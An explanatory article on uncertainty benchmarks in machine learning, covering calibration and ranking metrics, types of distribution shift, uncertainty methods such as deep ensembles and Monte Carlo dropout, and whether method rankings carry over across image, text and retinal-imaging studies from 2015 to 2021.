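# Uncertainty benchmarks across images, text and medical data, and whether gains on one task carry over to others

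## What an uncertainty benchmark measures

An uncertainty benchmark is a fixed collection of datasets, models and scores that machine-learning researchers use to test whether a model's stated confidence is reliable. Besides counting right answers, as an ordinary benchmark does, it checks whether a model that attaches 80% confidence to its answers gets about 80% of them right, and whether this stays true when the data change. If a model can flag doubtful cases, a doctor or driver can take over before an error does harm, but a confident error gives them no warning.

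Since 2019, several research groups have tested the same methods on photographs, text and clinical data. Their results help show whether a method that improves a model's uncertainty estimates on one task also does so on others, which no single dataset can show. This matters, for example, to a hospital that may well choose a method for its screening model because it did best on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Interpreting the results takes some vocabulary, because the studies change different things about the data and score the outcome differently.

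### Probabilities and shifts

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a photograph or a sentence, and assigns it to one of $K$ classes. A neural network first computes a raw number $z_k$, the logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax formula gives each class a value. The class with the largest value is the model's prediction, and that value is its confidence. The formula doesn't guarantee that this confidence behaves like a probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and its confidence in the digit it predicted still averaged 91%.

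In-distribution data are test examples from the same source as the training examples. If a street-scene classifier was trained on daytime photographs, its in-distribution data are more daytime photographs. For a model trained on product reviews, they are more reviews by the same customers, and for a model trained on brain scans, they are more scans from the same machines. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the test data.

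In covariate shift, the inputs change while the possible labels and their meaning stay the same. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, that leaves the distribution of labels for a given input, $P(Y\mid X)$, unchanged. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the image example of a vision system deployed at night, where the categories may be familiar but performance is likely to drop. For text, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, had models predict the star rating of Amazon reviews by people whose reviews were absent from the training data. For medical data, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a classifier to distinguish MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of cognitively normal people, and held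 back every scan from one model of Siemens scanner for testing.

Semantic shift means that test inputs belong to classes absent from training. For example, the street-scene classifier receives an image of a bicycle but has no training class for bicycles. A customer-service system that recognizes 150 kinds of request receives one outside all of them. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) provides a test set for this situation. The Alzheimer's classifier receives a scan with a stroke lesion, which Gutbrod and colleagues used as a test of semantic shift.

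Under covariate shift, a right answer still exists, and ideally the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. Under semantic shift, every available answer is wrong, so *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says the model should make no prediction.

The line between them is less clear than the definitions suggest. Gutbrod and colleagues had CT scans of the same people who appear in their MRI data. The diagnoses are the same, so by definition this is covariate shift, but CT shows brain shrinkage less well than MRI, so they grouped the CT scans with the unfamiliar conditions. Researchers also disagree about which inputs a detector should flag. *COOkeD* (2025) treats covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, on the grounds that a classifier should cope with them. Gutbrod and colleagues argue, in effect, that medical training data are often too scarce for a model to cope,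 and that detecting images from an unfamiliar scanner may be more useful. Two suites that both report "out-of-distribution detection" can therefore label the same kind of image differently. Difficulty also varies. In *COOkeD*'s terms, near-OOD data differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD data also look different and are easier to separate.

### Scores for the probabilities

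Accuracy is the share of $N$ test examples on which the predicted class $\hat y_n$ equals the true class $y_n$:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1(\hat y_n=y_n)$$

It ignores confidence entirely. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability that the model gave to the true class, and lower is better:

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n)$$

A probability of 0.5 on the true class costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.001 costs 6.9, so a few confident blunders can dominate the average. The Brier score is a squared error, and lower is again better. With $t_{nk}=1$ for the true class of example $n$ and 0 for the others,

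$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p(y=k\mid x_n)-t_{nk}\bigr)^2$$

Some papers leave out the division by $K$, which doubles every two-class score. In the two-class version above, a single wrong prediction can score at most 1. Because of this limit, the score responds little to the probabilities of rare events, which *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) lists as a drawback.

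NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, give the definition: the expected score is best when the forecast equals the true distribution, and only then. For two classes the Brier case takes one line. If an event has true probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

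$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term is outside the forecaster's control, and the other vanishes only at $p=q$. Shading a forecast up or down can only hurt.

Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, among predictions with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right: of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be correct. Since a finite test set has few predictions at exactly 0.8, they sort predictions into $M$ bins by confidence. For each bin $B_m$ they take the accuracy and the average confidence, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

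$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Using 15 bins of equal width, Guo and colleagues found calibration errors between 4% and 10% for most of the image and document classifiers they tried. Other authors use bins that each hold the same number of predictions, and the choice of bins affects the result. Seligmann and colleagues add a signed version that doesn't take the absolute value. Negative scores indicate overconfidence and positive scores underconfidence, although errors in opposite directions can cancel.

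ECE and the Brier score disagree in the following example. Ten patients take a test, six are sick, and two invented methods each give every patient a probability of being sick.

| Patients | Truth | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | sick | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | sick | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 6 | sick | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 7 and 8 | healthy | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 9 and 10 | healthy | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Method A predicts "sick" every time with confidence 0.6 and is right six times in ten. Its only occupied bin has accuracy 0.6 and confidence 0.6, so its ECE is zero. Method B makes six predictions with confidence 0.9 (patients 1 to 4, 7 and 8) and gets all of them right, a gap of 0.1 between accuracy and confidence. It makes four with confidence 0.7 and gets three right, a gap of 0.05. Its ECE is $0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.05=0.08$, and it is somewhat underconfident because its accuracy is higher than its confidence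 in both bins.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Method B | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.082 | 0.291 |

On ECE, Method A is flawless. By every other measure it is much the worse of the two, and any doctor would prefer B. A standard decomposition of the Brier score, which Ovadia and colleagues cite, shows where the disagreement comes from:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{uncertainty}-\text{resolution}+\text{reliability}$$

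Uncertainty depends only on the mix of labels, here $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort patients into groups with different actual rates of sickness, and reliability is the squared calibration gap. For Method A both are zero, which leaves 0.24. For Method B the sum is $0.240-0.173+0.015=0.082$. B's calibration error raises its score slightly, but its resolution lowers the score by more than ten times as much, an improvement that ECE has no term for.

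A model can reach an ECE of zero by reporting the base rate, the overall frequency of each class, for every input, because all its predictions then land in one bin where accuracy matches confidence. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) uses US retinal photographs, and 19.6% of the training images and 19.2% of the test images show sight-threatening disease. A model that gave every eye a 19.6% chance of disease would predict "no disease" with 80.4% confidence and be right 80.8% of the time. Its ECE would be 0.4%, far below what Guo and colleagues measured for most trained networks, yet it would never detect the disease. ECE can therefore easily mislead unless it is reported with accuracy or a proper score.

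### Scores for ranking doubtful cases

Much practical use of uncertainty needs no exact probabilities, only an ordering from safest to most doubtful. In selective prediction the model abstains on its least certain cases, and the score covers the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, pair a classifier $f$ with a selection function $g$, where $g(x)=1$ means "answer" and $g(x)=0$ means "don't know". Coverage is the share of cases that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

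$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb E[g(x)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\mathbb E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb E[g(x)]}$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Varying the confidence threshold traces a risk-coverage curve. Discarding low-confidence answers can greatly reduce the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a network with 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they kept 79% of the test images, the error rate on those was 0.9%.

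Medical papers usually state the share of cases referred rather than the share kept. In Band and colleagues' set-up, at a referral rate $\tau$, the most uncertain share $\tau$ of the images goes to an expert, and the model is scored on the remaining $1-\tau$. With the ten patients above and $\tau=0.4$, Method B refers patients 5, 6, 9 and 10 and is right about all six who remain. Method A has a perfect ECE, but it gives every patient the same confidence, so it can only refer at random and its accuracy stays at 60% on average.

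Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses the same kind of ordering for a different purpose. Each input gets an uncertainty score $u(x)$, often one minus the model's confidence, and a good score is higher for foreign inputs than for in-distribution ones. The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading as the probability that a random foreign input outscores a random familiar one, with ties counted as half:

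$$\text{AUROC}=P\bigl(u(x_{\text{out}})>u(x_{\text{in}})\bigr)+\tfrac12P\bigl(u(x_{\text{out}})=u(x_{\text{in}})\bigr)$$

Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two foreign ones score 0.3 and 0.6. Of the six pairs of one familiar and one foreign input, the foreign input scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5. The same formula measures error detection if wrong predictions replace foreign inputs, and Hendrycks and Gimpel used it for both. They also note that AUROC is less suitable when one group is far larger than the other, because it doesn't account for how rare the foreign inputs are.

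Halving every uncertainty score does not change AUROC or selective risk, but halving a model's probabilities could make its ECE much worse. These metrics measure different abilities, and they give conflicting results on real data as well as on invented patients.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Researchers often divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a blurred scan that even a perfect model could not settle. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more training data could in principle reduce it. One way to estimate the two is to ask several plausible versions of a model, with parameters $\theta$, for predictions on the same input. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and $I$ for mutual information,

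$$\underbrace{H\bigl[\mathbb E_\theta\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\bigr]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_\theta\,H\bigl[p(y\mid x,\theta)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If two versions of a model both give a disease probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each version has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. The main argument for methods that produce many predictions is that a single network does not allow this comparison.

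Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either depending on the model and the features it receives. Band and colleagues reasonably use total uncertainty for referral, because either source can make a diagnosis wrong.

Eight methods recur in the comparisons between tasks. The deterministic baseline is one ordinary network, trained once, whose softmax probabilities researchers use unadjusted. It requires the least compute, and researchers measure every gain against it.

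Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network by dividing all its logits by one number $T$ before the softmax, with $T$ chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 lowers the network's confidence. Accuracy does not change, because the largest logit stays the largest. In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a 100-class set of small photographs.

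Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a network at each step. Monte Carlo dropout also switches off random units at test time, runs the same input through the network many times and averages the predictions. Training takes no more compute than with ordinary dropout, but each prediction takes many passes.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, five in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' recommended default, which start from different random weights and train independently on the same data. Their predicted probabilities are then averaged:

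$$p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)$$

The members of an ensemble tend to learn different solutions, which give similar predictions on familiar inputs and different ones on unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble of $M$ members needs $M$ times as much compute for training and prediction as a single model, and $M$ times as much storage.

Mean-field variational inference is a Bayesian method that learns a probability distribution over a network's weights instead of a single best setting. Computing this distribution exactly is infeasible for all but small networks, so the method approximates it by giving each weight an independent Gaussian with a learned mean and variance, which doubles the number of parameters. At test time, the user draws sets of weights from these Gaussians and averages the predictions.

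Last-layer Laplace places a Gaussian around only the final-layer weights of a trained network. The curvature of the training loss sets the Gaussian's width. Where the loss is flat, the Gaussian is wide because many weight values fit the data about equally well. The method needs no retraining, but it treats the weights in earlier layers as certain.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) records a network's weights at intervals during the last phase of training and fits a Gaussian to them. Sampling from that Gaussian produces a set of related networks from one training run. Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, these networks are all close to the same solution.

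The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces a neural network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Spectral normalization limits how far each layer can stretch its input, so inputs far from the training data remain far from it in the network's internal features. SNGP uses a single network and needs little more than one pass per prediction.

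Each of these mechanisms depends on a condition that a new task may not meet. A temperature fitted on held-out data works on test data that resemble the held-out data. An ensemble helps if its members converge to different solutions. SNGP needs a distance measure that places unfamiliar inputs far from the training data, and distance may not mean the same thing for sentences as for retinal images. So there is no general reason to expect a gain either to carry over or to vanish.

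### Three meanings of "the gain transfers"

Gillis and Trappenberg rate many of these methods side by side and warn that uncertainty rankings depend on the dataset and the type of shift. How serious this is depends on what one means by "the gain transfers", which can mean at least three different things.

Saying that a gain carries over to a new task can mean three things. It can mean that the method still beats the deterministic baseline, which matters to a team deciding whether to use an uncertainty method at all. It can mean that the methods keep their order, which matters to a team choosing a method from someone else's leaderboard. Or it can mean that the gain keeps its size, which matters to anyone about to pay five times the computing bill for an ensemble. If every gain keeps its exact size, the methods also keep their order, but they can keep their order even when all the gains shrink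 to almost nothing.

Invented Brier scores for four methods on an image task and a text task show how the three can differ. Lower scores are better, and $d$ is the difference between a method's ranks on the two tasks.

| Method | Images | Rank | Text | Rank | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.100 | 1 | 0.205 | 2 | −1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.120 | 2 | 0.208 | 3 | −1 |
| SNGP | 0.130 | 3 | 0.200 | 1 | 2 |
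| Deterministic baseline | 0.160 | 4 | 0.210 | 4 | 0 |

All three uncertainty methods beat the baseline on both tasks, so in that sense the gain transfers completely. But the ensemble's advantage falls from 0.060 on one task to 0.005 on the other, or from 38% of the baseline's score to about 2%. The relative figure is safer to compare because the lowest achievable Brier score is higher on noisier tasks.

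For the order of the methods, the standard summary is the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and ignores the scores behind them. For $n$ methods without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. In the table the squared rank differences are 1, 1, 4 and 0, which sum to 6, so $\rho=1-36/60=0.4$. This modest agreement could easily be chance, since nine of the 24 possible orderings of four methods give a $\rho$ at least that high.

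The formula also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. On the text task, dropout and the ensemble differ by only 0.003, but their order counts as much as it would if the gap were ten times larger. The correlation depends on which methods are compared, too. The baseline, which everyone expects to lose, comes last on both tasks, and this agreement raises the correlation. Without it, the other three methods rank 1, 2, 3 on images and 2, 3, 1 on text, and the correlation drops from positive to $1-36/24=-0.5$.

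## The first comparisons across data types, up to 2019

Before 2019, researchers mostly ranked Bayesian methods for neural networks on ten small tables of data from the public University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository. Typical tasks were predicting the strength of concrete from eight measurements and the quality of red wine from eleven. In 2019, two groups moved to much larger datasets. A group at Oxford used retinal photographs, and a group mostly at Google compared up to seven methods on images, text, advertising records and DNA.

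### Rankings from small tables

*Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015) set the protocol that later papers copied. Its datasets are tables with 308 to 515,345 rows and 4 to 90 input columns. The network is tiny, with one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest tables. Researchers train it for 40 passes over a random 90% of the rows and test it on the other 10%. They average the results over 20 such splits, with fewer for the two largest tables.

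The target is a number, so the model expresses its uncertainty by predicting a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Papers report the root mean squared error (RMSE), which depends only on the means, and the log-likelihood, which also depends on the variances:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This is the negative log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so higher is better. If a prediction misses by 2 units, a stated $\sigma$ of 2 scores −2.1, an overconfident 0.5 scores −8.2, and a very cautious 10 scores −3.2.

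On these tables, how well mean-field variational inference did depended heavily on how researchers implemented it. Hernández-Lobato and Adams found that a 2011 version did "rather poorly". A year later, Bui, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Gaussian Processes for Regression using Approximate Expectation Propagation*, compared 16 models by log-likelihood and averaged each one's rank over the ten tables. The 2011 version came last, with an average rank of 15.1. The same kind of network with a newer way of estimating gradients averaged 9.0, ahead of Monte Carlo dropout at 12.1. With a second hidden layer it reached 7.5, the best of any neural network in the comparison, although deep Gaussian processes took the top four places. The two-layer network's results varied a lot between tables. It was the best model of all on three and did poorly on six of the other seven.

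Training times were also a problem. In *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) noticed that several researchers had trained their own new methods until they stopped improving, but had compared them with results from networks trained for only 40 passes. Mukhoti and colleagues retrained dropout for 4,000 passes. With tuning, its RMSE on the energy-efficiency table fell from 1.66 to 0.54, matching a newer method that had been compared with 40-pass dropout. Over all the tables, they judged that dropout outperformed three of four newer methods and came a close second to the fourth. A good part of the apparent progress on UCI therefore came from differences in training time.

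Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested deep ensembles of five networks under the same protocol. The ensembles matched or beat dropout on log-likelihood on every dataset, allowing for the error bars, but had slightly worse RMSE on some. They left out variational inference because dropout had already beaten the 2011 version, although another group ranked variational inference as the best of the neural networks at about the same time.

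The UCI protocol has no distribution shift, because the test rows come from the same table as the training rows. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added some tests with inputs of a kind not in the training data. They trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. Dropout gave confident answers for some of the letters, whereas the ensemble's uncertainty rose as they added networks to it.

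### Retinal photographs and the suspicion of overfitting

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, built a medical alternative to UCI. It was a smaller forerunner of the retinal benchmark by Band and colleagues. The model uses a 512-by-512-pixel photograph of a retina to classify whether the eye has sight-threatening disease, and the most uncertain cases go to an expert. The 35,126 training images and 53,576 test images come from the US. The benchmark also tests the same models under covariate shift, using photographs from India, where the equipment and patients were different.

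They trained nine networks for each method, starting from random weights, with about 2.5 million parameters per network. With no referral, all the methods did about equally well on the US images, with an AUROC of about 0.82. This makes the comparison after referral a fairly clean test of uncertainty, because no method starts out as the better diagnostician. These are the AUROC scores on the remaining images when the models refer half of them:

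| Method | US images | Indian images |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 0.881 ± 0.012 | 0.823 ± 0.012 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.878 ± 0.011 | 0.799 ± 0.003 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.872 ± 0.009 | 0.808 ± 0.007 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.866 ± 0.011 | 0.778 ± 0.001 |
| Deterministic baseline | 0.849 ± 0.011 | 0.763 ± 0.005 |
| Random referral | 0.818 ± 0.012 | 0.741 ± 0.012 |

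Variational inference performed worse than both dropout and the ensemble. Its AUROC deficit was about the size of the error bars on the US images but clearly larger on the Indian images. It still beat the deterministic baseline on both sets, so its gain over that baseline carried over from UCI to the retinal task, although its rank among the methods did not.

Filos and colleagues suspected that some methods "might be 'overfitting' their uncertainty" to the UCI tables. A model overfits when it fits the peculiarities of its training data, but here the overfitting would happen across a whole research field. Many groups try variants of a method on the same ten tables and publish the variants that score well. Over the years, even if nobody cheats, the priors, learning rates and other choices come to suit small tables and networks with 50 hidden units. Filos and colleagues also thought that UCI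 had distorted the direction of research. After Bui and colleagues published their ranking, several groups developed extensions of mean-field variational inference that needed more computation, while ensembles and dropout received less attention.

It is reasonable to suspect that the order of methods changed between UCI and the retinal photographs, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The claim that variational inference led on UCI rests on average ranks from Bui and colleagues, who didn't test deep ensembles. Filos and colleagues also print log-likelihoods from other papers for nine of the UCI datasets, and variational inference is the worst of three methods on seven of them. The average ranks in those figures are 1.3 for ensembles, 2.0 for dropout and 2.7 for variational inference, the same order as on the Indian photographs. The dropout figures are the old 40-pass ones, so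 training dropout properly would probably put variational inference further behind. Whether the order changed therefore depends on which implementation of variational inference is used for the UCI result.

Network size may also have mattered. Variational inference needs two parameters per weight, so Filos and colleagues gave it a narrower network to keep the parameter count equal. This made the comparison fair on memory but left the method with fewer weights than its competitors.

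### The same methods on images, text, ad clicks and DNA

The retinal study covers a single application. Ovadia and colleagues ran a broader comparison of a deterministic baseline, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and mean-field variational inference. They also tested two variants that need less computation because they apply dropout or variational inference only at the last layer. Except on ImageNet, they used an automated search to tune each method's settings to maximize the likelihood of in-distribution validation data.

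| Data | Network | Shifted test data | Foreign test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | LeNet, a small image network | Rotated or displaced digits | Letters |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | 20-layer residual network | 80 corrupted copies of the test set | Photographs of house numbers |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 50-layer residual network | 80 corrupted copies of the test set | None |
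| 20 Newsgroups, online posts | One-layer LSTM | Posts from ten unseen newsgroups | Sentences from another text collection |
| Criteo, records of online ads | Network with three hidden layers | Records with randomized categories | None |
| Genomics, bacterial DNA | Convolutional network | None | 60 unseen classes of bacteria |

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text word by word and was a standard choice before transformers replaced it. This one had only 32 units.

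Ovadia and colleagues shifted the two photograph datasets by applying 16 types of distortion, such as Gaussian blur, at five strengths each. This is covariate shift because the images change but their correct labels don't. Criteo has 37 million examples, with 13 numerical and 26 categorical fields, and the model predicts whether a user clicks on an ad. Here they replaced each categorical value with a random one at a set probability, which they raised to make the shift stronger. This roughly imitates how category codes appear and disappear over time in a live system.

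For the text task, the LSTM learned to sort posts from ten of the twenty newsgroups and was then tested on posts from the other ten. These posts are a semantic shift, like the unseen bacteria, because they belong to none of the classes the model learned, though Ovadia and colleagues call them shifted data. The text and DNA tasks can therefore show whether a model becomes less certain on inputs from unfamiliar classes, but they can't measure calibration on shifted inputs that still have a right answer.

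Good calibration on ordinary test data was a poor predictor of calibration under shift. Temperature scaling is the clearest example. Across the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, its calibration error (ECE) had a lower quartile of 0.022, better than the ensemble's 0.031, but an upper quartile of 0.180, worse than the ensemble's 0.110. When heavy distortion makes the network wrong much more often, its confidence falls too little, and a temperature fitted on clean data can't fully correct this.

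On Criteo, temperature scaling did worse than no correction. Its median ECE across the shifted versions of the data was 0.113, compared with 0.097 for the uncorrected baseline, and its Brier score was also worse. This could happen if the network was slightly underconfident on the validation data. The fitted temperature would then raise its confidence, including on shifted data, where it is wrong more often.

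Ensembles did best on most tasks and by most metrics. Ten networks have more capacity than one, so Ovadia and colleagues tested whether capacity alone explained this by doubling the filters in single CIFAR-10 networks, with and without dropout. The wider networks did no better under medium or strong shift. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the gain from ensembling. On the newsgroup posts, only ensembles were consistently less certain about the unseen groups than about the familiar ones, while the two last-layer methods made more confident errors than the baseline.

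The ensemble also came first on DNA, followed by dropout and temperature scaling. But even the ensemble did poorly on a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, where fewer than 65% of its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right.

The best method was different on MNIST. Mean-field variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones, because it was confidently wrong much less often. Outside MNIST the method was hard to train. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues made only one layer in each branch of the network variational, removed the normalization layers and carefully tuned the starting values. They could not get it to work well on ImageNet or with LSTMs. It did train on Criteo, but poorly. Its Brier score was 0.512 at the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile, about the same as a model would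 get by predicting "no click" for every ad with near certainty.

Dropout also had a better Brier score than the ensemble on Criteo when more than 60% of the categorical values were random. As the share of random values grew, the ensemble's resolution, its ability to separate likely clicks from unlikely ones, fell faster than that of any other method.

### How consistent the order was

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that the order of methods was "mostly consistent" across their experiments, except on MNIST. Their appendix has enough data to check this roughly for three of the datasets. The table below gives the median Brier score over the shifted versions of each dataset, not divided by the number of classes. The ranks in brackets cover the six methods with results on all three datasets.

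| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 (1) | 0.667 (1) | 0.366 (1) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 (2) | 0.754 (5) | 0.373 (2) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 (3) | 0.726 (3) | 0.391 (5) |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 (4) | 0.723 (2) | 0.379 (3) |
| Deterministic baseline | 0.425 (5) | 0.733 (4) | 0.385 (4) |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 (6) | 0.766 (6) | 0.396 (6) |
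| Mean-field variational inference | 0.363 | no result | 0.512 |

The rankings of the six methods on CIFAR-10 and Criteo have a Spearman correlation of 0.83. The ImageNet ranking has a correlation of 0.60 with each of them, and two random rankings of six methods agree at least that well about one time in eight. Much of the agreement comes from the ensemble always ranking first and last-layer variational inference always ranking last. Among the four methods in between, the correlation of ImageNet with either of the other datasets is −0.4. The table would have been useful to a team able to run an ensemble, but of little help in choosing a single network, because dropout is the best single network on CIFAR-10 and Criteo but does worse than the plain baseline on ImageNet.

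That result for dropout doesn't fit well with Ovadia and colleagues' remark that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling and the last-layer methods on photographs. The remark does hold for calibration, since dropout's median ECE on ImageNet was 0.043, second only to the ensemble's 0.032 and well below the baseline's 0.102. A method that is better calibrated than the baseline but has a worse Brier score has probably lost resolution. The lack of an automated search on ImageNet may have contributed, because a badly chosen dropout rate can easily reduce accuracy.

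Leaving out mean-field variational inference also makes the ranking of methods look more consistent across datasets than it was. The method is third of seven on CIFAR-10 and last on Criteo, and including it lowers the rank correlation between the two datasets from 0.83 to 0.54. It can't be included on ImageNet. A method that fails to train on a new kind of data has failed to transfer in the most practical sense, but a comparison limited to methods with results on every dataset leaves out that failure.

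The size of the gains did not carry over either. The ensemble improved on the baseline's median Brier score by 30% on CIFAR-10, 9% on ImageNet and 5% on Criteo. About a quarter of the Criteo examples are clicks, so predicting a 25% chance of a click for every ad would score about 0.375. At the median level of shift, the baseline was slightly worse than that and the ensemble slightly better.

The shifts were mostly artificial, such as blur of a fixed strength or category codes randomized independently of one another, and real data rarely changes in these ways. Filos and colleagues' photographs from India are a more natural test, but they cover only one disease and one change of source. The networks were also small or already dated, and both groups trained them from scratch, so neither study covers the large pretrained models that were starting to replace them. Four of the seven methods are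 versions of just two ideas, dropout and variational inference, each applied either throughout the network or only at its end.

Some support for ensembles came from outside classification. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, compared them with dropout on street-scene labeling and on depth completion, in which the network predicts distances rather than classes. They trained on computer-generated scenes and tested on real ones, a shift closer to what an engineer might meet. They objected that Ovadia and colleagues had covered only classification and had fixed the number of networks in the ensemble, although the earlier study did vary that number in a side experiment on blurred images. Gustafsson and colleagues therefore varied the number of ensemble members and dropout samples, and found that ensembles gave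 consistently more reliable uncertainty estimates.

Together these studies made it plausible that, beyond toy datasets such as MNIST, methods rank in the same order on different kinds of data, with ensembles first. The evidence for ensembles was fairly good for its time, though their lead later failed to hold on fine-tuned text models. The evidence for the rest of the ranking was thin. Properly testing whether the ranking carries over required a collection of more methods and tasks with shared code. Members of the Oxford and Google groups worked together on such a collection, presented in *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021).

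## How the shared suites of 2021 were built

Mukhoti and colleagues had shown on the UCI tables that a published gain can come from training the competing method poorly. Nado and colleagues saw the same problem in experiments on larger data. Many papers about uncertainty had no public code, and even on standard tasks the projects differed in network, data preparation and settings. In other branches of machine learning, researchers who rechecked a series of published improvements often found that a simple baseline worked best. So a reader couldn't tell whether a gain on photographs carried over to text by comparing two papers, because any difference might come from the tuning.

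Uncertainty Baselines, released in 2021, put many methods into one code library and mostly used datasets that researchers already knew. Shifts, released the same year, supplied new data from commercial services and scored every task in the same way, but tested few methods.

### Inside Uncertainty Baselines

In the library, a benchmark consists of a base network, a training dataset and a set of at least five metrics. A baseline is one method run on one benchmark. Nado and Tran (2021), in *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, counted 83 baselines, made up of 19 methods on nine datasets. These are five of the nine:

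| Training data | Task | Training examples | Test datasets | Base network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | Small photographs, ten classes | 50,000 | 3 | Wide ResNet 28-10 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 1,281,167 | 6 | ResNet-50 |
| CLINC | Requests to a dialogue system, 150 classes | 15,000 | 2 | BERT-base |
| Wikipedia Toxicity | Probability that a comment is toxic | 159,571 | 3 | BERT-base |
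| Diabetic retinopathy | Probability of disease in a retinal photograph | 35,126 | 1 | ResNet-50 |

The library covers images, text and the UCI tables. Wide ResNet 28-10 and ResNet-50 are image networks, while BERT is a language network that Google trained on a large body of text. Researchers then fine-tune BERT by continuing its training on a smaller dataset for the task at hand. Moving from CIFAR to CLINC therefore changes the network and its earlier training as well as the data. If a method leads on CIFAR but not on CLINC, researchers can't determine from the library alone which of these changes was responsible.

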